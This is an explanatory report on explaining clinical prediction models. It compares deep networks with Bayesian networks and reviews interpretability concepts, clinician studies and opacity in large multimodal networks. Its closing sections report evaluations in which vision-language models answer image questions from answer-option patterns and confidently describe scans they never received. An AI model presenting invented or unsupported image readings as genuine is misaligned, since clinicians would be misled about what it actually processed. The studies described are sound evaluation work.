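# Explaining clinical machine-learning predictions: deep networks and probabilistic graphs

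## Clinical predictions and the case for probabilistic graphs

A clinical prediction model is a rule, written by people or learned from data, that turns facts about a patient into a probability of a diagnosis or outcome. For example, a surgeon treating a woman with an ovarian tumour can perform a conservative operation or an advanced one, and the right choice depends on whether the tumour is malignant. The ADNEX model estimates the probability of malignancy before the operation. Suppose it gives her a risk of 25%.

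Whether that number justifies advanced surgery depends on a threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its worked example and reports that experts often recommend advanced surgery from a risk of 10% upwards. That threshold reflects a judgement about harms, namely that up to nine unnecessary advanced operations are acceptable for each one performed on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%. A woman with an estimated risk of 25% could therefore get the advanced operation from one surgeon and the conservative one from another, even if both accept the model's estimate.

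### What goes in, what comes out and how researchers judge it

A clinical prediction model uses predictors, such as age or blood pressure, to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a diagnosis or event. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on reporting studies of such models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later. Doctors use both to decide whether to order more tests or start a treatment. Familiar examples of prediction models are the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures. For a long time, researchers built most of these models by regression, which yields an equation that anyone can read and recompute. More flexible machine-learning methods usually yield no simple equation, and Collins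 and colleagues note that sometimes it is unclear even which predictors a model uses.

Researchers judge a model first by its discrimination, how well it separates patients with the outcome from patients without it. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Researchers also judge a model's calibration, how well its predicted risks agree with actual outcomes. For example, among women to whom ADNEX gives a risk of 25%, about a quarter should have a malignant tumour.

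The developers of ADNEX built it on data from 5,909 patients. A later study tested it on 894 other women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, and found an AUC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how much the AUC leaves out. If every risk that ADNEX produces were divided by 100, the order of the patients would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.91. But the woman at 25% would now have a predicted risk of 0.25%, and since no risk could exceed 1%, no patient would reach the 10% threshold and nobody would get the advanced operation. They argue that even good discrimination and good calibration together do not settle whether a hospital should use a model, because that requires an analysis of how much each kind of error harms the patient.

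### Deep networks, multimodal models and Bayesian networks

A deep network is a model that passes its inputs through many layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function replaces negative sums with zero. With this function, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives the numbers 4 and 1 passes on 1 (2 minus 1). If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −3.5 and it passes on 0.

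In their review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare a network's weights to knobs that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. They explain that in an image network, the first layer typically detects edges, the second arrangements of edges, and later layers combine these into parts of objects and then whole objects. The network learns these features during training, without engineers designing them. It produces scores for labelled examples, and a procedure measures the error. The procedure calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many small batches of examples until the average error stops falling.

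LeCun and colleagues wrote that a typical system of their time had hundreds of millions of weights. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly available medical network with 4 billion weights, which Google lists among the small models in its own comparison.

MedGemma 1.5 is also a multimodal model, which combines different kinds of input, such as images, notes and laboratory values. It takes CT and MRI scans (as stacks of up to 85 slices), pathology slides, chest X-rays, laboratory reports and health records. Most multimodal models in research are narrower. *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (Schouten, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 432 papers on multimodal deep networks, 3 of them from 2018 and 150 from 2024. The most common pairing was radiology with text. In 341 of the papers, a separate encoder turned each kind of input into a list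 of numbers, and the final layers worked on the combined lists.

Combining several kinds of data is attractive because it can make predictions more accurate. Schouten and colleagues found that adding a second kind of data raised the AUC by 6.2 percentage points on average. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) audited 177 studies and found that the combined model beat the strongest available single-source model in about 89% of them, with a median gain in AUC of 0.042. Part of the gain may come from weak comparisons, since it averaged 0.046 in studies that had fitted a separate model to every data source and 0.080 in the rest. Only about a quarter of the recent studies assessed calibration, and none of the 177 tested its model prospectively, by making predictions for patients whose outcomes had not yet occurred. The extra data do seem to carry information,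 but this literature contains hardly any evidence on how much they improve care.

A Bayesian network is a probabilistic graph in which nodes are variables, arrows show direct dependence and tables give conditional probabilities. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-variable example in which learning that a patient smokes raises the probability of lung cancer from 6.4% to 10%, which in turn raises the probability of a positive X-ray from 15.4% to 18.5%.

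### From abdominal pain to deep learning

Computers were producing probabilities of disease at the bedside before either deep networks or Bayesian networks were practical. In 1971 F. T. de Dombal and a team at the University of Leeds ran a program that gave probabilities for a short list of diagnoses, including appendicitis, in patients with acute abdominal pain. Doctors still took the history and examined the patient, and the program calculated the probabilities from the symptoms and signs they found. Over eleven months and 304 patients, the diagnosis it ranked first was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw the patient. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) later compared doctors' performance before and after eight centres introduced a similar small computer system, in a study of more than 250 doctors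 and 16,737 patients.

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, used if-then rules that its builders had collected from experts. Whenever it requested a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that required it. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital. In response to WHY, it lists three facts already established about the organism (its gram stain, its rod shape and its tolerance of oxygen). It then gives the rule: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The rule has a weight of 0.8 on MYCIN's own scale of certainty, which is not a probability scale. The doctor could then type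 HOW to see where any of the three facts came from. In this case, the doctor had supplied the gram stain.

According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, this facility began as a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe added to display the current rule in computer code. The group then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. Scott and colleagues concluded more generally that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

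Bayesian networks date from the 1980s and owe much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Kyrimi and colleagues write that most people regarded earlier attempts to apply Bayesian analysis to medicine as failures because the calculations were intractable. Thirty yes-or-no variables can combine in more than a billion ways, so a program that treats every combination separately soon becomes unworkable as variables are added. Efficient algorithms, beginning with Pearl's in 1988, and faster computers made networks of a realistic size usable. Thousands of publications on Bayesian networks in health care followed, but Kyrimi and colleagues found very little sign that clinics were using them.

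Deep learning took longer to arrive. Several groups independently discovered its training procedure in the 1970s and 1980s, but by the late 1990s, as LeCun and colleagues recall, most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks. Interest revived around 2006, and the medical papers that Schouten and colleagues counted appeared a decade or more later. Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022) observe in *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* that physicians have needed to know why a system proposes a diagnosis or treatment since the first expert systems, such as MYCIN. They say machine learning has made this need more acute because it is often unclear how its models reached a result.

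### The argument for graphs

*Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Agard, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bayesian networks to meet that demand, and makes nearly all of the case that this report examines. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The paper describes a patient in intensive care with probable pneumonia, a temperature of 39.1 °C and a lactate level of 4.2 mmol/L, whose white cell count, blood cultures and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) have not come back from the laboratory. A Bayesian network can estimate the risk of sepsis from the fever and the lactate alone, and revise the estimate when the next result arrives.

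More broadly, they argue that clinicians need to trace at least part of a tool's reasoning to keep their share of responsibility for the decision. A graph shows this reasoning, which is hidden in many machine-learning models. The Bayesian networks for sepsis that they review reached AUCs between 0.84 and 0.97. They expect doctors who can follow the chain from findings to prediction to have more confidence in the tool and stay in control of the decision.

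Set out in order, and in slightly more general terms, the argument has five premises:

1. A clinician who acts on a prediction should be able to check the reasons for it.
2. Clinicians cannot check the reasons of a large deep network.
3. They can check the reasons of a probabilistic graph.
4. The graph predicts well enough.
5. Checkable reasons lead to better-placed trust and better oversight.

The conclusion is that clinicians should have the graph when either a graph or a large deep network could inform a decision. The argument covers only those two kinds of model. Combi and colleagues also count decision trees, rule-based models and linear approximations among the models that people can understand directly, so a hospital would need a further reason to choose a graph over one of these.

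The premise that clinicians should be able to check the reasons for a prediction is a claim about good practice, so experiments alone can't settle it. The premises about what clinicians can and cannot check depend on the models and on what "checking" requires. Deep networks and probabilistic graphs would no longer differ in this respect if a separate method could reliably recover a deep network's reasons, or if a graph large enough for real patients were just as hard to follow.

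The argument also needs a standard for "well enough" that limits how much discrimination or calibration a hospital may give up for readable reasons, because a doctor may serve patients worse with a poor prediction they understand than with a good one they don't. The last premise is about people, so only studies of clinicians using these models can test it. Trust is better placed when clinicians follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. An explanation that made them more willing to follow every prediction, including the wrong ones, would count against the premise.

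## What a clinician needs from an explanation

The argument for probabilistic graphs starts from the claim that a clinician who acts on a prediction should be able to check the reasons for it. What a model must explain depends on how the clinician will use the explanation. One that helps a radiologist catch a mistake may be useless for choosing a drug. Some philosophers reject the claim and hold that good evidence that the model works is enough to justify acting on its predictions.

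### Six terms and one X-ray

Suppose a deep network reads a chest X-ray and gives the patient a 90% probability of pneumonia because of the letter R that marks the patient's right side on the image. One hospital in the training data used a distinctive R and also treated many pneumonia patients, so the letter predicted the label. A second program then produces a heat map, which colours the areas of the X-ray that it calculates influenced the prediction most. It colours a hazy patch at the base of the right lung, where a radiologist would look, instead of the letter.

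This example is invented, but real networks have had the same fault. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes an investigation which found that some networks for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays relied on side markers or the patient's position instead of signs of disease. Such a pattern, which predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the disease, is called a shortcut.

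Transparency concerns what people know about a model as a product. Abgrall and colleagues define it as the degree to which users and others receive suitable information about a device's intended use, development, performance and underlying logic. Even if the maker of the X-ray network published the names of the training hospitals and every test result, the radiologist would still not know why the network gave this patient 90%.

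Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model's internal workings. A small decision tree is highly interpretable, while a deep network is barely interpretable, even with a heat map. An explanation is an account of why the model gave a particular output. A decision tree is explainable by design because the path through it is the explanation. The heat map is a post hoc explanation because a separate program made it after the prediction. However, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

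The heat map is plausible because it seems right to the radiologist, but unfaithful because it doesn't describe what the network did. If the colour had covered the letter R, the map would have been faithful but implausible, and the radiologist would have known to disregard the 90% probability. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can produce misplaced confidence. A radiologist can judge plausibility by looking at the map, but judging faithfulness requires an experiment on the model, such as covering the R and seeing whether the probability falls.

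Causability, a term from Andreas Holzinger and colleagues, is the degree to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding. According to Mattioli and Pelillo, a clinician with such an explanation can reason about causes, compare the output with medical knowledge and ask what would happen if something were different. Even a faithful heat map can fail to provide this understanding. Abgrall and colleagues point out that these maps show where a model is "looking" but not what it "sees". If the network really had used the hazy patch, the doctor still would not know whether it had responded to infection, fluid or a collapsed part of the lung, which call for different treatments. Researchers assess causability by studying users, so a persuasive but unfaithful explanation could still score well.

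### Four uses of an explanation

A clinician might want an explanation in order to spot a wrong prediction, choose an action, justify that choice to the patient, or find faults in the model.

A clinician can spot a wrong prediction by comparing the explanation with what they know about the patient. For example, if a sepsis alarm is based mostly on a high lactate level, a clinician who knows that the patient has just had a seizure, which also raises lactate, has reason to doubt the alarm. This only works if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the prediction was actually based on. If it listed the patient's fever instead of lactate, the clinician wouldn't know that the seizure might have caused the alarm.

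To choose an action, a clinician needs to know about causes. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German heart-care staff a model that estimates the risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, from seven blood values. One explanation, a counterfactual, listed changes to the blood values that would lower the predicted risk, such as a higher haemoglobin level. A cardiologist warned that this might wrongly prompt someone to give a transfusion. Another participant objected that doctors cannot directly influence NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart that had a large effect on the prediction. The counterfactuals correctly described which changes to the inputs would lower the model's calculated risk, but this doesn't mean that changing those blood values would help the patient.

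A doctor who has to justify a decision needs grounds for thinking it is a good one. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish this kind of justification from an explanation, which describes why a reasoner reached a judgement. They imagine software that highlights the features of a breast scan that led a model to classify the patient as high risk. Even if those features seem relevant, highlighting them gives a physician who disagrees with the model little reason to change their mind.

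What an explanation should include also depends on who will use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of decision support in that field, suggests that an endoscopist may need to know where a lesion is and which features point to competing diagnoses, whereas a patient needs to know in plain language what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes the options. Doctors may also be thinking about legal liability. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) examines how physicians connect a system's possible errors with their own legal risk, and notes that they already order extra tests and refer patients to specialists partly to protect themselves against malpractice claims.

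Finding faults in a model usually means looking at its behaviour across many patients. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large collection of hospital data, without anyone selecting the variables first. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The association was real, but the model could misjudge patients' chances of survival if the pattern of religious visits changed. An engineer with access to the whole model can find such a variable more easily than a doctor at the bedside, although seeing why it is a problem takes some knowledge of hospitals.

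### What clinicians say they need

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni and colleagues surveyed clinicians and tried to turn their stated needs into technical properties that developers could build into explanations. They presented explainability as a way to earn clinicians' trust so that they would keep using the models.

More recent interviews suggest that clinicians often want information about the model as a whole. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts between August and November 2024. The participants commented on three documents describing the same Bayesian network: a technical summary of the kind developers write for each other, a short sheet in the style of a drug label, and a document that followed the TRIPOD+AI checklist.

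Most of the clinicians wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. One asked whether a model would still suit a patient with N2 cancer if all the training patients had N1 disease, a lesser spread to the lymph nodes. They also wanted to know how many patients the developers had used, and they found the AUC hard to apply. One clinician said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 still isn't good if its balance between missed cases and false alarms is wrong for the question at hand. Some of the AI experts proposed that the software refuse to make predictions for patients outside its scope. The clinicians were divided on this, and one argued that a doctor should judge whether an age limit makes sense for a fit 72-year-old.

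Mingels also gives an example of what can go wrong without such information. The INFLUENCE tool estimates the risk of recurrence in patients who have completed curative treatment for breast cancer. Using it to decide on the initial treatment led to inadequate recommendations. An explanation of the individual prediction would probably not have exposed this mistake, but a prominent statement of the tool's intended use might have.

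The interviews contain little about how a model gets from one patient's data to a prediction, partly because the documents described the whole model and so led the conversation towards its data and performance. The sample was also small, and the eight clinicians were probably more interested in AI than most doctors. All eight worked in specialist centres, and 18 of the 26 clinicians invited did not take part. The team stopped recruiting at a fixed number rather than when new interviews stopped yielding new themes.

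Mingels and Penders (2026) published a second analysis of the same 16 interviews in November, examining how the clinicians made sense of AI in their work. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about guidance they could act on, and their needs varied with their role and the clinical situation. They largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors.

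Clinicians respond somewhat differently when they see explanations of individual predictions. Haas and colleagues showed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist three explanations of one prediction for one patient. SHAP, a common software tool, displayed each blood value's share of the prediction as a bar. The counterfactual explanation was a table of alternative values. A method called Anchors gave a short rule about two blood values that was enough to put the patient in the high-risk group.

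Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. They liked its speed and its resemblance to familiar charts, although seven were unsure at some point what its values meant. Six misread the counterfactual table as a series of measurements over time. Ten thought the rule was too simple, and the internist complained of already knowing it. Eight wanted a combination of methods, such as a SHAP chart by default and counterfactuals on request.

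SHAP was popular partly because its explanation agreed with participants' own clinical judgement, as ten of them remarked. One cardiologist said they would have expected NT-proBNP to matter most. This agreement is evidence that the explanation was plausible, but participants had no way to test whether it was faithful to the model, and with only one case they could not compare explanations of right and wrong predictions. Haas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which ten clinicians reviewed COVID-19 cases with explanations from a Bayesian network, SHAP and a third method. The clinicians preferred SHAP because it seemed simpler.

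*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preference in a larger American survey. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians completed a questionnaire about five synthetic patients, all of whom a deep network had flagged as being at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care. They rated their agreement that each explanation increased their trust in the prediction, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The average ratings were modest, between neutral and "agree somewhat", at 0.54 for explanations that score each input's contribution, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Thirty of the 39 preferred to see only the few most important inputs.

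Physicians in the survey considered explanations more important after working through the cases, while nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow protocols more closely, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do, but the survey did not measure workflows. An expert had checked that all five patients seemed to be at high risk, so although trust increased, the survey cannot show whether explanations help people tell good predictions from bad ones.

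Patients may want something different from what doctors expect. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a news report from November 2026, describes a study based on clinical scenarios in which physicians and patient proxies (people standing in for patients) both valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms. The proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. One of the German cardiologists, however, had thought the table of counterfactuals unsuitable for patients, who in that doctor's experience want to know whether things will get better or worse. Satisfaction is a weak test, though, because people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood.

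### The case for reliability without reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come before explanation. Hatherley and colleagues, who disagree, set out his reasoning. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and why lithium stabilises mood remains uncertain after half a century of use. Patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows how. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its doctors can understand it, some patients will get worse care. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of some benefit that outweighs this harm.

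In a related argument from 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output if a reliable process produced it, and that the process can be shown to be reliable without seeing inside it. The evidence can come from validation studies, checks that results hold up under changed conditions, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They think someone must still deliberate about which action is desirable, because a reliable output does not settle what the doctor should do.

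Abgrall and colleagues offer a possible example from the operating theatre. The Hypotension Prediction Index forecasts low blood pressure from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery, using variables its developers selected from millions of candidates. Its output has no straightforward physiological explanation, but an anaesthetist can respond to the warning and soon see whether the pressure falls.

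Some clinicians share this outlook. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, the participants saw explanations from two methods that disagreed. In one case, one method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm as the main factor, and the other omitted it. The disagreement did not trouble the participants much as long as the alert was accurate. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it is up to the staff to find out what is wrong with the patient.

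But both alerts in the study were correct, so ignoring the disagreement did no harm. An unfaithful explanation does the most harm when it makes a wrong prediction look right.

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that the comparison with aspirin is an argument only against a complete ban on opaque models, and that readable models may still have advantages that justify preferring them. They then give two reasons why the most accurate model might not be the best for patients. First, doctors may refuse to use a model they cannot understand, in which case its accuracy benefits nobody. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. This aversion is more common when users see the algorithm as opaque. Second, whether a more accurate diagnosis improves health depends on what doctors and patients do with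 it. Hatherley and colleagues also question whether readable models have to be less accurate.

The point about refusal holds only as long as doctors refuse. Rahman and colleagues concluded that explanations matter most for winning initial trust and become less important as clinicians gain experience with a tool. If so, a hospital might need them mainly in the first months of use. Other critics argue from principle. Mattioli and Pelillo report that Christian Herzog thinks trust requires justification and accountability as well as accuracy. They also report that Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want medical explanations to contain causal hypotheses that researchers can test.

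The analogy with drugs also requires more evidence than a high AUC. A good drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, and none of the multimodal studies that Feng audited had even tested its model prospectively. A doctor who prescribes lithium without knowing its mechanism still knows whom it is for, what dose to give and when to avoid it. The Dutch clinicians asked for the corresponding facts about a model, namely its intended patients, error rates and limits. Transparency is therefore still necessary, even where London's argument removes the need for interpretability.

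### Which uses survive the objection

Clinicians seem to need an explanation of a model's prediction least when they are justifying a choice to a patient. A doctor can recommend lithium by citing trial results, and can likewise recommend surgery by citing a well-tested risk estimate. A patient may still ask why their own risk is high, and a doctor who doesn't know how the model reached its estimate can't fully answer. But doctors also can't fully explain why many drugs help some patients and not others, and few people would conclude that doctors should stop prescribing those drugs.

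Reasons matter more for choosing an action, at least with some predictions. A surgeon who has settled on a threshold can act on a risk from ADNEX without knowing how the model arrived at it. But the right response to an alert that a patient will probably deteriorate within 24 hours depends on whether the cause is sepsis, bleeding or something else. The staff can examine the patient to find out, as the Australian nurse said, but an explanation that pointed to the cause would save time. It would have to be right about the patient's body as well as the model, which is difficult for any method that only reports how inputs affect a prediction.

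Evidence that a model is reliable does little to reduce the need to find its faults. If developers test a model on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, a shortcut will improve the test results, so the model will look reliable because of its fault. Tests at other hospitals might reveal the problem, but they would show only that performance had dropped, and the developers would still need to find the cause to fix it. However, this supports only the premise that somebody, not necessarily the clinician who acts on the prediction, should be able to check the model's reasons. That premise is weaker than the one in the argument for graphs.

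Spotting wrong predictions is the use of explanations that most directly concerns the clinician at the bedside. Evidence of reliability describes only a model's average performance. If a model is right for 90 patients out of 100, that figure does not identify the ten for whom it is wrong, but a faithful explanation might. The clinician must also use the explanation well. Suppose a doctor overrules ten of 100 yes-or-no predictions. If four of those ten were wrong, the doctor corrects four errors and introduces six, so the number of right answers falls from 90 to 88. If six were wrong, it rises to 92. When all errors are equally harmful, overruling helps only if more than half of the overruled predictions were wrong. The interviews and surveys described here did not measure whether explanations help clinicians exceed that threshold. Measuring this requires experiments that include wrong predictions.

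## Why large multimodal networks resist inspection

One premise of the argument for graphs is that clinicians cannot check a large deep network's reasons for a prediction. Someone who doubts this could examine the network's weights and the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a patient's data, or could use a separate program to explain the prediction afterwards. An explanation drawn from the network itself is more likely to be faithful, since it would describe the network's own working, but it is much harder to produce.

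### Secrecy, training and complexity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell pointed out in 2016 that an algorithm can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because the person looking at it lacks the technical training to read it, or because it is too complex for anyone to follow.

Whether a model is kept secret has little to do with whether it is a deep network or a probabilistic graph. A hospital that sends scans to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cannot see the weights because OpenAI doesn't publish them, but a contract or a law could give the hospital access. Google publishes the weights of MedGemma 1.5. A company could also keep a Bayesian network secret.

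Understanding a medical model takes training in both machine learning and medicine. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define opacity relative to the observer. A model may be opaque to developers who cannot interpret its computations, to scientists who see no link between those computations and their own field, or to lay users who cannot make sense of it in everyday terms. An engineer could follow every multiplication in an X-ray network and still not know which ones concern the heart. A cardiologist could help only if the engineer first translated the numbers into medical terms.

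Even when the weights are public and the reader is an expert, a large network's complexity makes it hard to inspect. Reading the 4 billion weights of MedGemma 1.5 at one per second would take about 127 years. But size alone doesn't prevent inspection. A hospital's records also contain billions of numbers, but a clerk can find the few that matter because each has a label, such as a patient's potassium level on a certain date. A network's weights have no labels, and several features of deep networks make it hard to add them.

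### Why the numbers have no obvious meaning

A network can spread a concept over many units. Suppose one layer of an X-ray network must represent three findings with only two units, which can output negative numbers. It could represent fluid as (1, 0), infection as (−0.5, 0.87) and a collapsed lung as (−0.5, −0.87). An engineer who looks only at the first unit and sees −0.5 cannot tell infection from a collapsed lung.

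The next layer can still recover the finding. A unit that multiplies the two numbers by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the results gets about 1 for infection and −0.5 for fluid or collapse. If it replaces negative sums with zero, it responds only to infection. The scheme is less accurate when an X-ray shows both fluid and infection, because the pair is then (0.5, 0.87) and the unit outputs about 0.5 instead of 1. If such combinations are rare, using fewer units may be worth the occasional error. Researchers call it superposition when a layer represents more concepts than it has units. A real layer has thousands of units, and the engineer isn't told which patterns of numbers represent which findings.

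Units also interact, so the effect of one input can depend on another. In the earlier unit with weights 0.5 and −1, raising the first input from 2 to 4 raises the output from 1 to 2 if the second input is 0. If the second input is 5, the weighted sum is negative either way and the output stays at zero. Such interactions are common in medicine (a fever is more alarming in a patient on chemotherapy), but a doctor can name both factors. In a deep network, the inputs to most units are the outputs of other unnamed units, which depend in turn on the layer below.

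Knowing exactly what data a network learned from doesn't settle its reasons either, because many different networks can fit the same data equally well. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. In the example of the letter R, suppose that both the letter and a hazy patch appear on every pneumonia X-ray at the training hospital and on no others. A very simple model calculates

score = *a* × haze + *b* × letter

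where haze and letter are 1 if present and 0 if absent. Whenever *a* + *b* = 1, every pneumonia patient scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. A model that looks only at the lung (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) and a model that looks only at the letter (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) make identical predictions for every patient at that hospital. At a hospital with plain markers, the lung model still gives pneumonia patients a score of 1, but the letter model gives them 0.

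The random values from which a deep network starts training can help determine which solution it reaches, and nobody can identify that solution simply by reading the network's parameters. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google repeatedly trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values. The resulting versions scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but their scores differed much more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

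Multimodal models add a further difficulty because their final layers combine the numbers from the image, the text and the laboratory, and the output doesn't show how much each contributed. *ModaLens* (2026) measured the contributions by removing inputs. A medical vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, answered one yes-or-no question about each of 3,199 cases, with or without the patient's image and radiology report.

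| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question, report and image | 93.1% |
| Question and report | 91.3% |
| Question only | 84.6% |
| Question and image | 77.3% |

Accuracy with the question alone was so high because "yes" was the right answer in 84.6% of cases. Adding the image to the report raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, while adding it to the question alone lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. A doctor therefore could not look up a single figure for the image's contribution, even one averaged over thousands of cases.

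### Side markers and race

These properties make it easy for networks to rely on shortcuts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays, often taking the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the label. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed in 2021 that these networks did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. The networks had relied partly on side markers and the patient's position, the shortcuts already mentioned. DeGrave and colleagues discovered this by using heat maps and a second network, rather than by reading weights. The second network redrew negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, which exposed the features that separated the two groups.

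A radiologist can see a side marker once someone points it out, but other cues are harder to identify. Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could learn to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do. The networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays and also succeeded with CT scans and mammograms. Obvious proxies did not explain the result, since body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. The networks could still predict race from X-rays filtered so heavily that a person could not recognise any anatomy in them.

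This study showed that a network can extract information about race from scans, but not that any particular diagnostic network uses that information. A hospital worried that its own network does so could not check by having its radiologists look at the images.

### Answers without the image

A vision-language model can also go wrong by answering a question about an image without using the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft tested for this by giving six models multiple-choice questions that paired a short case description with medical images, then removing the images. The accuracy of GPT-5, then a leading model, fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on one set of 743 questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on another set of 1,141.

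Many of those questions may have been answerable from the description alone, so Gu and colleagues picked out 175 that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, when guessing would give 20%. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, even though the correct answer was still on the list. The model had apparently beaten chance partly by learning which sets of options tend to go with which answer. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer, which is what a doctor would want it to do.

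In another test, the researchers took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. The lower score is also still well above chance. GPT-5 seems to have used the images some of the time, but a doctor could not have told from a single answer whether it had done so.

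The text that accompanies a prediction can make inspection harder, because a model may describe an image it never received. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, put 200 questions about images to several leading models of late 2025 without supplying any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose scans and skin photographs that did not exist, its answers leaned towards disease and often named urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload failed, a clinic might therefore receive an alarming report instead of an error message.

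Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a large set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same set, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average and produced explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The model succeeded by using patterns in how people had written the questions, so its score is better evidence about the test than about radiology. The result still shows that a fluent description of an X-ray is no evidence that a model has processed one. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and they did not identify the internal mechanism behind the invented descriptions.

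Doctors also read the history before they look at a scan, so using the text is not a fault in itself. The danger is that a doctor will mistake the model's answer for an independent reading of the image. Suppose the history leads a doctor to put the probability of pneumonia at 50%. A colleague reads the X-ray separately and reports pneumonia nine times as often in patients who have it as in patients who don't. If the colleague reports pneumonia, the probability should rise to 90%, but it should stay at 50% if the report comes from a model that relied only on the same history.

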